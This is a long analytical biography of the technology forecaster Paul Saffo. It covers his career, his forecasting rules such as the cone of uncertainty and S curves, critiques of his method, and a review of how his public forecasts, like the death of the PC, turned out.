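# Paul Saffo: career, forecasting method and public views

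## From law to the Institute for the Future

Paul Saffo (born 1954) is a technology forecaster in Silicon Valley who advises companies, governments and non-governmental organisations on large, long-term changes. He trained as a lawyer, spent about two decades at the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation in California, and taught forecasting in Stanford University's School of Engineering.

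### Forecasts, predictions and the word "futurist"

Saffo distinguishes between prediction and forecasting, terms that most people use interchangeably. In his usage, to predict is to name one outcome, while to forecast is to map the range of outcomes now possible. He told InfoWorld in 1997 that his job was to map a "cone of uncertainty" spreading out from the present, and to say what lies within it. The cone widens further into the future because more can happen in ten years than in one.

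His case against prediction is partly metaphysical. He said in the same interview that predicting assumes a deterministic universe, in which the plan already exists and the predictor merely sees it early. Seeing it would be useless, since nobody could change it. When the interviewer, Richard Adler, asked what one thing he would like to know about the world a century on, Saffo could not think of any. Anything known for certain about the future would already have to be fixed, which he considers logically impossible. Forecasting leaves room for action, because people who have thought through the likely outcomes can make some of them more likely and others less. He called prediction "the cardinal sin" of his business in Educom Review's *Paul Saffo Interview* (1998).

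The argument proves less than he wants it to, because a person can think one outcome 80 percent likely without believing in fate, as weather forecasters do every day. He also doesn't always keep to a range of outcomes. In the Educom Review interview, he predicted that the owners of websites like MSNBC would eventually shut them down. The more useful part of the distinction is a rule he gave in the same interview, that a forecaster should know at what level of detail the good information runs out and should tell the client which parts of the forecast are uncertain.

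Saffo says he does not sell single answers, but his clients may want them. In August 2007 he told the Churchill Club, a Silicon Valley speakers' forum, that he did real work for real clients who wanted real answers. SKMurphy's *Paul Saffo on Forecasting Innovation in Silicon Valley* (2007), a report of the talk, records the impression that such clients like a single tidy narrative. It also notes that Saffo's cone tended to unfold around one trend, or one trend giving way to another. This is only one listener's impression, but it points to commercial pressure on Saffo to give a single answer.

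He is just as particular about his own job title, and has objected for decades to journalists calling him a futurist, though his reasons have shifted. In 1998 he told Educom Review that the word had once belonged to what he called a sort of neo-Fascist Italian movement, and that the people who now use it tend to describe what the world will be like without explaining how it will get there. In October 2000 he told a journalist in Stockholm, for SKF Evolution's *Paul Saffo*, that futurists are excited about some aspect of the future, while he advocates no particular outcome. "I'm more boring than a futurist," he said. He expanded on this in a February 2006 San Francisco Chronicle interview that a colleague from the institute quoted on the blog Boing Boing. He called futurists advocates and himself a "professional bystander" who keeps his opinions about what should happen out of his judgement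 of what will happen.

The historical objection is weak. Italian Futurism was an art movement that began in 1909, ten years before Mussolini founded his first Fascist groups, and a shared name does not tie a modern consultant to it. The objection to advocacy is stronger, since people who want an outcome tend to overestimate its chances. It is slightly at odds with his 1997 claim that forecasting helps people influence what happens. The two are consistent if the forecaster describes the possibilities and the client chooses among them, which seems to be Saffo's view.

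His efforts had little effect on the press. The Japan Times' *A thinker's journey back to the future* (2000) introduced him as a man who makes his living as a futurist. John Brockman, who profiled him in Edge's *Digerati* (1996), nicknamed him "The Oracle". A year later, Saffo told InfoWorld that oracles are very dangerous things to be around. Even the *Interviews* list on Saffo's own website includes a piece titled "Futurist Paul Saffo on Design".

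### Education and legal work

At Harvard, Saffo studied what he described to Educom Review as a "funny mix" of anthropology, computer science and the history of science. He was interested in how technology and culture affect each other, and still was in 1998. He told InfoWorld that in his later job he was both a historian of technology who spends most of his time on technologies that don't exist yet and a cultural anthropologist who studies information technology. One of his examples was the pager, which American doctors used differently from housewives and children. In Shanghai, before mobile phones caught on, people wrote little code books and sent each other numbers that stood for whole messages. He argued from cases like this that technology only makes change possible, and that people's responses to it drive the change.

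He then earned law degrees at Cambridge and Stanford and was editor-in-chief of an international law review, a post he attributed to his interest in policy. *About Paul*, the biography on his website, lists the three universities without years.

Saffo chose law because he thought it was where technology and society met. He later called the choice his first lesson in forecasting, one in which he got "the macro right and the micro wrong". Legal policy was as interesting as he had expected, but he found that being a lawyer meant doing a lot of boring things that only lawyers do.

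He saw the same kind of mistake in other people's forecasts. He told Educom Review that around 1986 and 1987, the pundits expected hypertext (text with links to other documents) to reach the public on interactive CD-ROMs. It arrived as the World Wide Web instead, and the CD-ROM remained a curiosity. A forecaster who had predicted then that ten-year-olds would fetch cartoons from computers in Japan, and that their parents would go online to buy paper books, would have sounded far less sensible than the pundits.

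Before he became a forecaster, Saffo practised law in Silicon Valley, working with venture funding and start-ups. He told SKF Evolution that the experience was invaluable and gave him "a front row seat for watching innovation at work". It is unclear how long he practised or with which firm. In 2002 he belonged to Stanford Law School's advisory council on law, science and technology, according to CIO Insight's introduction to his *Expert Voice* (2002). In *Digerati* he complained that baling wire and duct tape held the intellectual property system together, but he did not want anyone to replace it. He argued that lawyers do a worse job when they write rules for something that has not quite arrived than when they codify after the fact, which amounts to advising legislators not to act on forecasts.

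### What the institute did

Former researchers from the RAND Corporation, a think tank with roots in American military planning, founded the Institute for the Future in 1968 with a Ford Foundation grant, according to Stanford Libraries' *Institute for the Future* (2018), a guide to its collected reports. The institute opened in Middletown, Connecticut, and moved its headquarters to Menlo Park, California, in 1970. It stayed there for most of Saffo's time at the institute and later moved to nearby Palo Alto. At RAND, one founder, Olaf Helmer, had helped develop the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give their judgements anonymously and revise them over several rounds.

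Helmer and his colleagues had set out three aims in a 1966 prospectus: to explore the possible futures of the United States and the world, to work out which were desirable, and to find ways of making those more probable. Saffo's bystander would pursue only the first aim, so by the definition he gave the Chronicle forty years later, the founders of his own institute were at least partly futurists.

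The institute got its money from government grants and contracts and from work for companies. Its catalogue of early reports lists what appear to be sponsors' names in brackets, with AT&T after a study of the telephone industry from 1970 to 1985 and NSF, presumably the National Science Foundation, after a workshop on science policy in Connecticut. Business became more important over time. The institute started a programme for corporate associates in 1975 and its Ten Year Forecast, which became its main product, in 1978. The sociologist Herbert Smith later interpreted the shift to this proprietary forecast as a renewed focus on business when public funds were growing scarce.

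Saffo joined an organisation that already sold much of its work to companies. In 1998, Educom Review described the institute's customers as Fortune 100 companies and government agencies, and Saffo's own clients as major computer, telecommunications and media companies. Porchlight Books' *Bob Johansen*, a biography of one of his colleagues, lists Procter & Gamble, Disney and UPS among the institute's clients, but gives no dates and does not connect Saffo with any of them.

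In 1986, about a year after Saffo started, the institute produced reports on computers, consumer electronics, electronic components, telecommunications networks, electronic information services, drugs and medical equipment, according to the inventory in the Online Archive of California's *Institute for the Future*. Saffo worked on information technology. *Emerging Media*, a list in the institute's archive, includes an October 1988 paper that he and Johansen wrote for a Columbia University project on broadband networks. Its title refers to four scenarios for business use, which fits Saffo's habit of thinking in ranges. He also wrote an essay on technical invention and social innovation for an Aspen Institute conference on electronic publishing and personal software.

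Some of Saffo's work began with observations about the equipment around him. The Los Angeles Times' *Changing Workplace*, published in November 1989, quoted a passage in which he recalled his surprise that his laser printer had more memory than the computer it served. He imagined an "intelligent desk" that would coordinate the fax, the file cabinet and the workstation. By 2002 his main interest had moved to cheap sensors, which he expected to give computers the equivalent of eyes and ears.

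Saffo told Educom Review that most of his forecasts looked three to ten years ahead, although some questions allowed a view of fifty years or more. SKF Evolution reported a typical range of five to ten years, and occasionally thirty. When people asked him what would happen to a technology, he first asked what time frame they had in mind. He thought the long view was useful even to managers who planned by the quarter, and compared it to an aircraft's artificial horizon, which keeps a pilot oriented when nearby events are confusing. He would ask what a piece of news implied for twenty years later, and also what a trend that would take twenty years to mature meant for the coming Monday.

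The institute had formal methods, but Saffo called forecasting systematically applied common sense. Professionals bring more discipline to something people already do. He told InfoWorld that a couple choosing between a fixed-rate and an adjustable mortgage are making a long-term forecast of the American economy, whether they realise it or not.

One example of Saffo's work began when he drove past a sign in Mendocino County, in northern California, that read "End Emergency Call Boxes". It struck him as odd, though at first he could not tell why. The sign told drivers that they were entering a stretch without roadside emergency telephones. He decided that expectations had changed, and that being out of reach had become unusual enough to warrant a warning. This led him to the idea, he told SKF Evolution, that the microprocessor had defined the 1980s, while the 1990s were about how people were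 connected to things.

Saffo calls such a clue an indicator, a small fact that does not fit present expectations and may be an early sign of change. The story illustrates the idea well, but it is weak evidence. A highway department has an ordinary safety reason to tell drivers where the telephones stop, and a single sign cannot support a conclusion about two decades of technology. Saffo was already describing the move from processing to communication in *Digerati* in 1996, four years before SKF Evolution published the anecdote, and he did not date the drive. The sign may have given him the idea, or it may have been a good illustration of one he already had.

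### Titles and dates

CIO Insight dated Saffo's career as a forecaster from 1985. Later descriptions of his position at the Institute for the Future differ, and several present him as its head. Utne Reader's *Paul Saffo* (1995) called him "director of" the institute. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit on whose board he sat, called him "the director" in its biography, *Paul Saffo*. Brockman used both "director of" and "a senior member of" in a single chapter.

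| Year | Source | Saffo's description | President of the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Los Angeles Times | specialist | Roy Amara |
| 1995 | Utne Reader | director of the institute | Ian Morrison |
| 1996 | Edge | director of; a senior member of | Morrison, then Bob Johansen |
| 1997 | InfoWorld | director at the institute | Johansen |
| 1998 | Educom Review | a director | Johansen |
| 2000 | SKF Evolution | the director | Johansen |
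| 2002 | CIO Insight | a director | Johansen |

Saffo was a director of the institute but never its head, as the last column shows. Roy Amara led it from 1971 to 1990. Ian Morrison joined as a research director in 1985 and became president five years later, according to Penguin Random House's *Ian Morrison*. The Conference Board's *Dr. Bob Johansen* dates Johansen's presidency from 1996 to 2004. Peter Banks and then Marina Gorbis followed him. Morrison's first post suggests that "director" was a rank for senior staff, and a journalist could easily turn "a director" into "the director". The profiles contain other errors too. SKF Evolution gave Saffo's age as 42 in 2000, which does not fit a birth in 1954, and Educom Review gave the institute's age as 28 when it was 30.

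*About Paul* lists Saffo's former position as "Director and Roy Amara Fellow". The fellowship is named after Roy Amara, who was the institute's president when Saffo joined. Amara is best known for Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is unclear when Saffo received the fellowship.

Saffo took at least two long breaks from the institute. He spent the first at Stanford, in about 1996–97, studying past technologies to understand present ones. The second began in 2006, according to *Never mistake a clear view for a short distance* (2009), a blog post that reproduced his Wikipedia entry. He was still on leave in August 2007, when he was teaching at Stanford and told the Churchill Club that a proper sabbatical takes the same commitment as joining the witness protection programme, because one has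 to change one's e-mail address and telephone number and stay out of the office.

Saffo does not seem to have returned to the Institute after his sabbatical. The copied Wikipedia entry says he left in 2008, but its preceding sentence describes him as still on sabbatical, so the year is uncertain. SKMurphy's report of the Churchill Club talk and the date of the blog post place his departure between August 2007 and May 2009.

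## His forecasting method and his teaching at Stanford

### The Stanford posts

Stanford's School of Engineering appointed Saffo a consulting associate professor in 2006, according to Silicon Valley Challenge (2006), a blog for a summit he had agreed to join. The job overlapped with his leave from the institute. In 2008 he was also a visiting scholar at Media X, a research network at the university. Later biographies, including the Computer History Museum's, call him an adjunct professor in the engineering school.

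Saffo most likely stopped teaching at Stanford in 2024 or 2025, but the sources conflict. The Dubai Future Forum's speaker profile, which was online in July 2024, described him as teaching foresight there. By 2025, his biography for a Stanford Law School conference said in the past tense that he had taught for two decades. *About Paul* says "over two decades" and lists the professorship among his former posts. New Heroes' *Paul Saffo*, a profile that appeared in March 2026, and Saffo's own home page both say he still teaches forecasting at Stanford, but they are probably out of date. Stanford's course catalogue listed no courses under his name in June 2026.

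It is also unclear when he started teaching. More than two decades of teaching would mean he started by about 2004, but his earliest dated appointment is from 2006. Either he taught in some lesser role first, or he rounded up from eighteen or nineteen years.

The biographies describe his subject at Stanford as "foresight" or "forecasting" but do not name a course, a reading list or an assignment. The best guide to what he taught is probably "Six Rules for Effective Forecasting", which he published in the Harvard Business Review in July 2007, a year after his appointment.

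### The six rules

The article gives forecasting a modest aim, which is to tell people "what you need to know to take meaningful action in the present", as quoted in the Long Now Foundation's *Six Rules for Effective Forecasting*. Saffo had been trying out such rules on audiences for some time. In November 2005 he offered an earlier set to a conference of chief information officers in Phoenix, according to McGee's Musings' *Paul Saffo on rules for forecasting* (2005). Saffo (2008) gave a looser and longer list in *Embracing Uncertainty*, a talk for the Long Now Foundation in San Francisco.

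| Harvard Business Review, July 2007 | Long Now talk, January 2008 |
|---|---|
| Define a cone of uncertainty | Map the cone; use wild cards to push its edges out |
| Look for the S curve | Change is never linear |
| Embrace the things that don't fit | Look for indicators |
| Hold strong opinions weakly | Assume you are wrong, and forecast often |
| Look back twice as far as you look forward | Look back twice as far |
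| Know when not to make a forecast | – |
| – | Cherish failure; be indifferent; embrace uncertainty |

Nova (2007), in *Paul Saffo's tools and hints about forecast*, read the article as two thinking tools, the cone and the S curve, with a set of heuristics. That reading is fair because the cone and the curve are the only parts a forecaster can draw.

The forecaster starts the cone at a particular moment or event and sets a time frame. The cone's edges are the most extreme outcomes that are still possible, and the outcomes inside it are not given probabilities. To find the edges, Saffo uses wild cards, events that seem unlikely but would change a great deal. He told the Long Now audience that people can avoid ridicule for a weird idea by calling it a wild card. He recommended science fiction as a source of wild cards because teenagers pick up ideas from it and build some of them fifteen years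 later.

Saffo uses the S curve to judge timing. A new technology spreads slowly, then fast, then levels off, while people expect change to follow a straight line. They therefore expect too much early on and too little later, which is Amara's law in graphical form. Saffo calls the bend where growth takes off an inflection point. (In mathematics, the inflection point is in the middle of the curve, where growth is fastest.) The forecaster looks at how long people have worked on a technology, how often it has failed and how many people use it to judge how far away the bend is.

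In his August 2007 talk to the Churchill Club, which SKMurphy reported, Saffo said that the curve surprises ordinary people only once, when a thing that never worked finally does, but surprises technologists twice. They underestimate how long success will take, lose heart and move on just before the bend, and then underestimate how far the technology will spread. *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Key Note* (2008), a report of a talk he gave that November, adds that people looking ahead tend to squeeze all the exciting events together, although history has long dull stretches.

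Saffo trusts old adoption curves because he thinks the way people adopt technology hardly changes. He told InfoWorld that it had not changed substantially in four centuries, and that the new is a thin veneer on a mass of the old.

Under the third rule, the forecaster collects indicators, the misfit facts that Saffo found on his drive through Mendocino County. At the Churchill Club he called them "prodromes", a medical word for early symptoms, and he also listens for a "Doppler shift whistle", like the changing pitch of an approaching train. One indicator he brought to the talk was a Faber-Castell calculator with a slide rule on the back, which he said most people misread. The slide rule was there for functions too complex for early chips. Calculators mainly replaced pencil and paper, and since ordinary people far outnumbered engineers, the market was much larger than the one for slide rules.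 He also showed the $100 laptop that Nicholas Negroponte's group had designed for poor countries. He said it might fail, but it had already prompted competitors to start work on a $99 machine.

This is a good habit because it makes the forecaster ask what an odd product reveals about demand or cost, even if nobody buys it. SKMurphy's *Another Perspective on Paul Saffo’s Forecasting Talk Aug 28* (2007), a second account of the talk, summed it up as caring about what a thing means, not whether it succeeds or fails. An indicator yields a hypothesis, and Saffo offers no rule for how many indicators make a trend.

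The fourth rule is his motto, "strong opinions, weakly held", which he says he has used since the mid-1980s. A forecaster never has all the information, so Saffo advises reaching the best conclusion possible at once and then trying to prove it wrong. He told Educom Review in 1998 that people usually do the reverse, taking a very long time to reach an opinion and then defending it against the evidence. In a 2008 blog post he described working through "a sequence of lousy forecasts". He makes a tentative forecast, tears it apart, and uses what he learns to decide which information to look for next. After a few rounds he has a forecast he can use.

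The motto is hard to square with the cone, because following it means reaching one conclusion at a time, while the cone is meant to keep many outcomes in view. The simplest way to reconcile them is to treat the opinion as a guess about the cone, about where its edges lie and which trend runs through the middle. Saffo does not seem to have said this explicitly.

Saffo's rule of looking back twice as far as forward means that a ten-year forecast needs at least twenty years of history. In January 2008 he used it to find a pattern of one key component per decade. Microprocessors shaped the 1980s and led to the personal computer. Lasers, which carried the communications traffic, shaped the 1990s and led to the World Wide Web. Cheap sensors were shaping the 2000s, and he expected them to lead to a "robot takeoff". Looking back this far protects a forecaster from mistaking last year's trend for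 a lasting pattern. But Saffo's pattern has only two completed cases, and a historian could pick other components for the same decades.

The sixth rule, knowing when not to forecast, is the only one that can result in no forecast. Sometimes the cone of uncertainty is too wide to be useful. Saffo had already told Educom Review that how far he could see depended partly on how the client framed the question and partly on "where we are in the cycle". A consultant who sells forecasts has a reason to overlook this rule, and it has no counterpart in the Long Now list.

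### The driverless-car races

Saffo's best worked example is a race for driverless cars in the Mojave Desert. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held it in March 2004 and again in October 2005. He recalled in the Long Now talk that only four cars started in 2004 and none finished. The next year, all 23 cars started and five finished. He saw this as an inflection point, and said such points are "tiptoeing past us all the time".

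Saffo illustrated most of the other steps in the rest of the talk. He placed the 2004 failure on the flat part of the S curve, before the bend. One of his two indicators was a collision of 108 human-driven cars in fog on a California freeway, around the time the robot cars were succeeding in the desert. The other was a survey of Roomba owners, in which two-thirds had named their robot vacuum and one-third had taken it on holiday. Looking back over two decades suggested to him that sensors were the next important component. He concluded that robots were about to take off.

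The indicators vary in strength. The Roomba survey is evidence that people will accept robots in their lives and even become fond of them. The pile-up is only a coincidence, because one crash cannot show whether machines drive more safely than people. An attempt to prove the conclusion wrong seems to be missing. One obvious objection was that the desert course had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic, so a car that could follow a dirt road might still be a long way from coping with a city.

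Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the general public around Phoenix in 2020, fifteen years after the second race. In 2026, driverless taxis are a paid service in several American and Chinese cities, but most cities in the world have none.

Another of Saffo's rules, that a technology takes twenty years to become an overnight success, seems to fit driverless cars if the twenty years began with the 2005 race. Driverless taxis were becoming an ordinary way to travel in a few places around 2025. But Saffo had also called the race an inflection point, which in his account comes after the twenty years. Fast growth should then have followed the race, and for more than a decade it did not.

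Saffo could reasonably answer that the race marked a bend in the curve of what the cars could do, and that the number of people using them followed a separate, later curve. In about a year and a half the cars went from complete failure to five finishers, and he was right to think this more important than most people did. But the two curves were at least fifteen years apart, and a client deciding when to invest would have needed to know which one he meant.

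### Twenty years from when?

The lack of a defined starting point weakens the twenty-year rule. Engineers in Germany and the United States were already building self-steering vans in the mid-1980s. The desert races came twenty years later, so the rule also holds from that start if success means finishing a race. The wait for driverless taxis, counted from the same start, was closer to forty years.

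Saffo's account of the web is similarly loose. He told Educom Review that it arrived about on time, because the internet was around twenty years old and hypertext was "more than 20". He then dated the word hypertext to the early 1960s and the modern idea to Vannevar Bush in the 1940s. The web took off in the 1990s, about thirty years after the word and fifty years after the idea.

Saffo advised people who want a quick success to look for something that has been failing for twenty years and build on it. The advice works when the technology is on the flat part of an S curve, but at that stage a technology that is about to take off can look identical to one that never will, and only the successes later become examples. Saffo often says that most things fail, but testing his rule would require a list of everything that had been failing for twenty years at some date and a count of how many succeeded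 soon afterwards. He does not appear to have published such a list.

The twenty-year rule is still useful as a warning against impatience. A related saying is "never mistake a clear view for a short distance", which New Heroes illustrates with a hiker who can see a distant peak perfectly but knows little about the canyons in between. A client who hears this saying in 2005 will not plan for driverless taxis in 2008. But the saying gives no date, and the number twenty makes the rule sound more exact than it is.

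### Objections to the cone and the motto

Sean Murphy, who reported on the Churchill Club talk for SKMurphy, objected that the cone seemed to follow only one trend at a time. In Saffo's examples, television created broadcast media, time-sharing computers created e-mail, and the web grew out of the failure of interactive television, on which a billion dollars had been spent. Murphy compared this to Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which one dominant paradigm gives way to the next.

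He suggested starting instead from the "analysis of competing hypotheses", a method from intelligence work. The analyst lists several explanations or outcomes, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. Murphy thought this suited technology markets, where several products may compete in several segments at once. His example, from a book by the historian Elting Morison, was naval gunnery, where someone following only the gun barrels would have missed how much gunners improved. Stronger barrels, better optical sights and a gear that corrected for the ship's roll were combined, and within six years gunners went from two hits in twenty-five minutes to fifteen in one minute.

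Murphy was judging from a talk and an article, and Saffo may have done more with his clients. But Saffo's favourite surprise supports the objection. He told Educom Review that the internet and hypertext were both about due, but that nobody expected them to collide. A cone drawn around either one would probably have left out the web.

Cedric Chin, who writes about business, criticised the motto in Commoncog's *‘Strong Opinions, Weakly Held’ Doesn't Work That Well*. He had tried to use it between 2013 and 2016, partly in strategy meetings with his boss. According to Chin, people who know only the slogan use it as permission to argue loudly for a bad opinion and drop it later without consequence, while people who have read Saffo's explanation still cannot tell from it how much evidence should change their minds.

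Chin gives the example of a company that enters what looks like an easy market. Over a few months it notices competitors' brochures in a client's office, then hints from industry groups, then more competition for deals. None of these is enough to overturn a strong opinion, and the motto allows nothing between holding the opinion and dropping it. Chin preferred the practice that the psychologist Philip Tetlock recommends in *Superforecasting* of stating a claim that can be checked by a certain date, giving it a probability, and adjusting that probability as news arrives. He and his boss would say they were about 70 percent sure of a market and agree to look again in September.

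This is one man's experience, and Chin has since changed his mind. In April 2026 he added a note telling readers to "please ignore this entire essay", because he had worked out how to use the motto. His solution is to commit to an opinion and state in advance what one expects to see if it is right, which makes it easy to notice when the expectation fails. This makes the motto usable by adding a step that Saffo's version lacks. Saffo tells forecasters to look for contrary evidence, but he doesn't tell them to decide beforehand what would count as enough.

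Saffo does not appear to have answered Murphy or Chin. The closest thing to a reply is a conversation he had with Tetlock in the spring of 2013, which Tetlock recounts in his book and Commoncog quotes at length. Tetlock co-led a team in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, organised. He mentioned one of IARPA's questions to Saffo, whether North Korea would try to launch a multistage rocket before September. Saffo thought it was trivial. He said a few colonels in the Pentagon might care, but the more fundamental question was "How does this all turn out?"

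He had a point, because clients rarely lose money over the date of one rocket test. But nobody can score an answer to his question, so a forecaster who takes on only questions like it can never find out how good he is. Tetlock broke the large question into many small ones, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear device or shell the South, and combined the answers. Saffo could have done the same with the desert race by giving odds that a company would sell driverless rides by 2015, by 2020 and by 2025. He would have kept his large question and given his clients a way to check him.

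### The handbook

Saffo told Educom Review in 1998 that there was "no formula" to his work, which was mostly a matter of peripheral vision. He was more favorable toward formal methods by 2007, when he told the Churchill Club that analytical techniques were becoming robust enough to complement the intuition most forecasters relied on. He cited the Singapore military's "horizon scanning" for early signs of threats.

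He is now co-editing the fourth edition of *Futures Research Methodology*, a handbook of such methods, for the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. The third edition (Glenn and Gordon, 2009) runs to about 1,300 pages. Of its 39 chapters, 37 cover methods, with the history, uses, strengths and weaknesses of each, and the other two are an introduction and a concluding synthesis. Theodore Gordon was also a founder of the Institute for the Future.

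Several chapters cover subjects that Saffo treats informally, including wild cards and environmental scanning, the organised search for early signs of change. The chapter on substitution analysis deals with how one technology replaces another, which is close to his S curves. Other chapters cover approaches he has been reluctant to adopt. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz wrote the chapter on prediction markets, in which people bet on the sort of narrow, checkable question that he dismissed to Tetlock.

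About Paul and the Long Now Foundation's biography both call Saffo co-editor of the fourth edition and describe the handbook as the field's "single most authoritative source". The fourth edition was still in preparation in November 2025, although both descriptions suggest that it was already out. The Millennium Project (2025) reported that month that Saffo and Jerome Glenn were updating the third edition, with special attention to adding AI to the methods, and seeking funding. Saffo was coordinating the work, with contributions from the heads of many of the network's national branches. The Millennium Project's summary of the same meeting listed the new edition among its initiatives for 2026.

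In February 2026 the organisation released a Spanish translation of the third edition, according to The Millennium Project's *Spanish Edition of Futures Research Methodology 3.0 Now Available Online* (2026). In July its overview of its work still listed the third edition as the current handbook. It has not announced a publication date or table of contents for the fourth.

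## Essays, press quotes and how his forecasts turned out

Clients paid for many of Saffo's forecasts, but he also made many public in magazines, newspapers and interviews. In the late 1980s he wrote a column for Personal Computing magazine. The Online Archive of California's *Columns by Paul Saffo, 1988*, an inventory of one folder in the institute's papers, lists "The Paper Revolution" (July 1987), "What's Beyond Paper?" (December 1988), "Surfing for Information" (July 1989) and "Invasion of the Laser Crud".

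The articles that Saffo lists in *Essays*, a page on his website, run from 1986 to 2021. He wrote for Wired in the early 1990s. He set out his forecasting rules in the Harvard Business Review in 2007 and wrote for it again in 2009. Between September 2007 and September 2008 he wrote six pieces for ABCNews.com, on subjects including driverless cars, Barack Obama's appeal online, pedestrians who text and the Treasury's bank bailout. In 2010 and 2011 he wrote five for the San Francisco Chronicle, including one headlined "The Bay Area needs to act like a city-state". An editor may have written that headline, but it sounds like advocacy, and Saffo had told the same newspaper in 2006 that he was a professional bystander.

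Saffo also has two books published in Japan. One is a collection of his essays, *Dreams in Silicon Valley*, which was on sale there by March 1998, according to the biography attached to his *Disinter-remediation* (1998), the abstract of a conference talk. The other, *The Road from Trinity*, contains his essays on the atomic bomb, with photographs by Naonori Kohira. Saffo describes visiting the Trinity test site in New Mexico in July 1995, on the fiftieth anniversary of the first explosion, and then Hiroshima, where he reflects that a primitive bombsight computer, not a human hand, released the bomb. The closest the book comes to a forecast is a warning that terrorists may "before long" carry nuclear weapons. No terrorist has used one so far, but the word "may" made this a weak prediction.

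### A source for reporters

Many more people read Saffo's quotes than his essays. In Edge's *The Oracle* (1996), the Saffo chapter of *Digerati*, John Brockman called him a "rapid-fire quote machine" and collected comments on him from nine people in or around the industry. Stewart Brand, founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, said that nobody in the business "gives better quote", and that any journalist who called Saffo found someone who knew the day's news and its deeper significance. John Markoff, who covered technology for the New York Times, called him "the industry's dancing bear" and said Saffo had given him the best pull quote of his career, "There's a lot of heavy clicking going on out there", for an article about sex on the internet.

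Most of the others also praised how Saffo talked or connected ideas. Only the computer columnist John C. Dvorak commented on how often he was right. Dvorak said, without giving examples, that Saffo, like all other futurists, was "wrong most of the time".

Journalists kept asking Saffo for quotes. According to his *Interviews* page, in the week Apple announced the iPhone in January 2007, he spoke to ABC News about Apple's television box on the 10th, to Wired News about the phone on the 11th and to the BBC about open-source software on the 13th.

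Quoting Saffo gives a reporter on deadline a short sentence that fits the day's news into a longer story, from someone who doesn't work for the company in the news. But a ten-word quote leaves out his reasoning, and it has no room for a time frame or for the range of outcomes that he considers essential to a forecast. Readers also can't tell whether a company in the story is paying him. His clients came from the same industries that reporters asked him about, and Educom Review named none of them. Newspapers seldom check how a source's old quotes turned out.

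### The death of the PC

"The personal computer died this month," Saffo (1991) wrote in *Farewell, PC*, published in the New York Times on 13 October 1991. Apple and IBM had just announced an alliance, and he took this as their belated admission that the future lay in machines as different from the PC as the first PCs had been from their predecessors.

He compared the PC to the horseless carriage, which in his view had changed people's expectations more than their lives. PC users had daydreamed of electronic cottages and settled for word processors and spreadsheets. Two out of three white-collar workers had no PC at the office, fewer than a fifth of American homes had one, and nobody could show convincingly that PCs improved the results of a whole organisation. He blamed the design of the PC, a stand-alone machine that handled a wide range of tasks but none particularly well.

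Saffo expected two kinds of machine to take over from the PC, which would still exist but be as obscure as the typewriter. Workstations built for communication would sit on desks. Information appliances, portable devices each made for one everyday task, would fill pockets, purses, briefcases and cars "in a few years". These would look nothing like a PC and be almost cheap enough to throw away.

A year earlier, in *It's an Era of 'Information Appliances'*, Saffo (1990) had set a firmer deadline, writing in the Los Angeles Times that these machines would replace the PC "before the decade is out". He has not softened the forecast since, and the line about typewriters in Elon University's database of early internet predictions matches the copy on his website.

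Saffo's forecast of obscurity for the PC was wrong. *Post mortems for the PC* (2026), by a reporter who began covering the industry in 1988, puts sales at less than 20 million a year in 1988 and more than 300 million at their peak, with over two billion PCs in use today. Saffo read his ownership figures as evidence of failure, but a product that had reached a fifth of homes about ten years after its launch could just as well have been on the slow early part of an S curve. His own rule was that success takes twenty years, and the PC was only about halfway through that period.

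Saffo was right that people would carry computers in their pockets. For a while they carried the kind he expected, with separate organisers, cameras, music players and navigation devices. Then the smartphone, a general-purpose machine, replaced most of them. It often costs hundreds of dollars and does many jobs less well than a specialised tool would, the same compromise he thought would finish the PC.

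One forecast in the 1990 article fared better. Saffo described a device much like a modern tablet, with a screen the size of a thick legal pad, a stylus and a cellular modem, which travellers would use to trade information with the office. He expected it to take most of a decade, but Apple's iPad arrived two decades after the article.

He also misjudged who would build the new machines. He doubted that IBM and Apple could move fast enough and thought small new companies would probably shape the market. In 1996 he told Brockman that companies selling unique products, like Apple, were losing. Apple was losing money that year, but in 2007 it released the iPhone, which set the pattern for later smartphones.

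Saffo's best defence is that the stand-alone PC did disappear. In 1990, when office networks were mostly used to share printers, he wrote that a workstation without a connection would be as useless as an unconnected telephone. In 1997 he told InfoWorld that the PC was a "phantom", because networks had changed what it was for and only the general shape of the box had stayed the same. On this view, the networked PC was the workstation he had forecast. But buyers still called it a PC, ran the same kinds of software on it and owned more PCs than ever. Saffo partly conceded the point in 1998, when he told Educom Review that the biggest surprise was how persistent the traditional vision of personal computing had been. He blamed Microsoft, whose success he thought had held back innovation.

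His mistake fits a pattern Quartz found when it reviewed 25 technology predictions from about 1993 to 1997. The worst predictions assumed that the technology's limits at the time were permanent. Saffo treated isolation as fundamental to the PC, but a modem or a network card could connect it to other computers.

Others have made similar forecasts since. The technology columnist Robert Cringely (2016), in *the personal computer approaches retirement age*, wrote that the desktop had turned into the smartphone and that the PC was almost ready to retire. A commenter replied that serious work would still need a large screen, a full-size keyboard and a mouse. Forrester's *Enough Already With The "Death Of The PC Era" Garbage* (2013) supports the commenter. It reported that 53 percent of information workers worldwide used three or more devices for work. Computers were still central, and people used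 the newer devices alongside them.

Saffo's error about the PC came partly from his long-held belief that digital technology would multiply devices instead of merging them. He told Brockman in 1996 that "digital convergence is not happening", and told Educom Review two years later that the future was not about squeezing every gizmo in the house into "one super device". He was right that the television and the computer would remain separate machines in the living room, but wrong about portable devices, which merged into the smartphone. Cannon (2008) reports in *Convergence 08 Paul Saffo Keynote* that Saffo was still asking an audience in November 2008, more than a year after the iPhone went on sale, whether technology was really converging.

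### Filters, crowds and "social dynamite"

Saffo did better when he forecast what people would need from the internet. In a 1994 Wired essay, which Elon University also recorded, he wrote that an avalanche of content would make context the scarce resource. He predicted that the future would belong to whoever controlled the tools for filtering, searching and making sense of the content, not to the owners of the content or the cables. Google's founders started their company four years later. The forecast is probably his best of the decade, because he identified where the profit would come from and ruled out the two sources that media and telephone companies were betting on.

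His forecast in Wired the year before was less successful. Saffo argued that the division between author, editor and audience began with movable type and would "not survive this decade", as quoted by Elon University. In 2000, publishers still employed editors and most readers did not write or edit, though blogs and Wikipedia later blurred the three roles.

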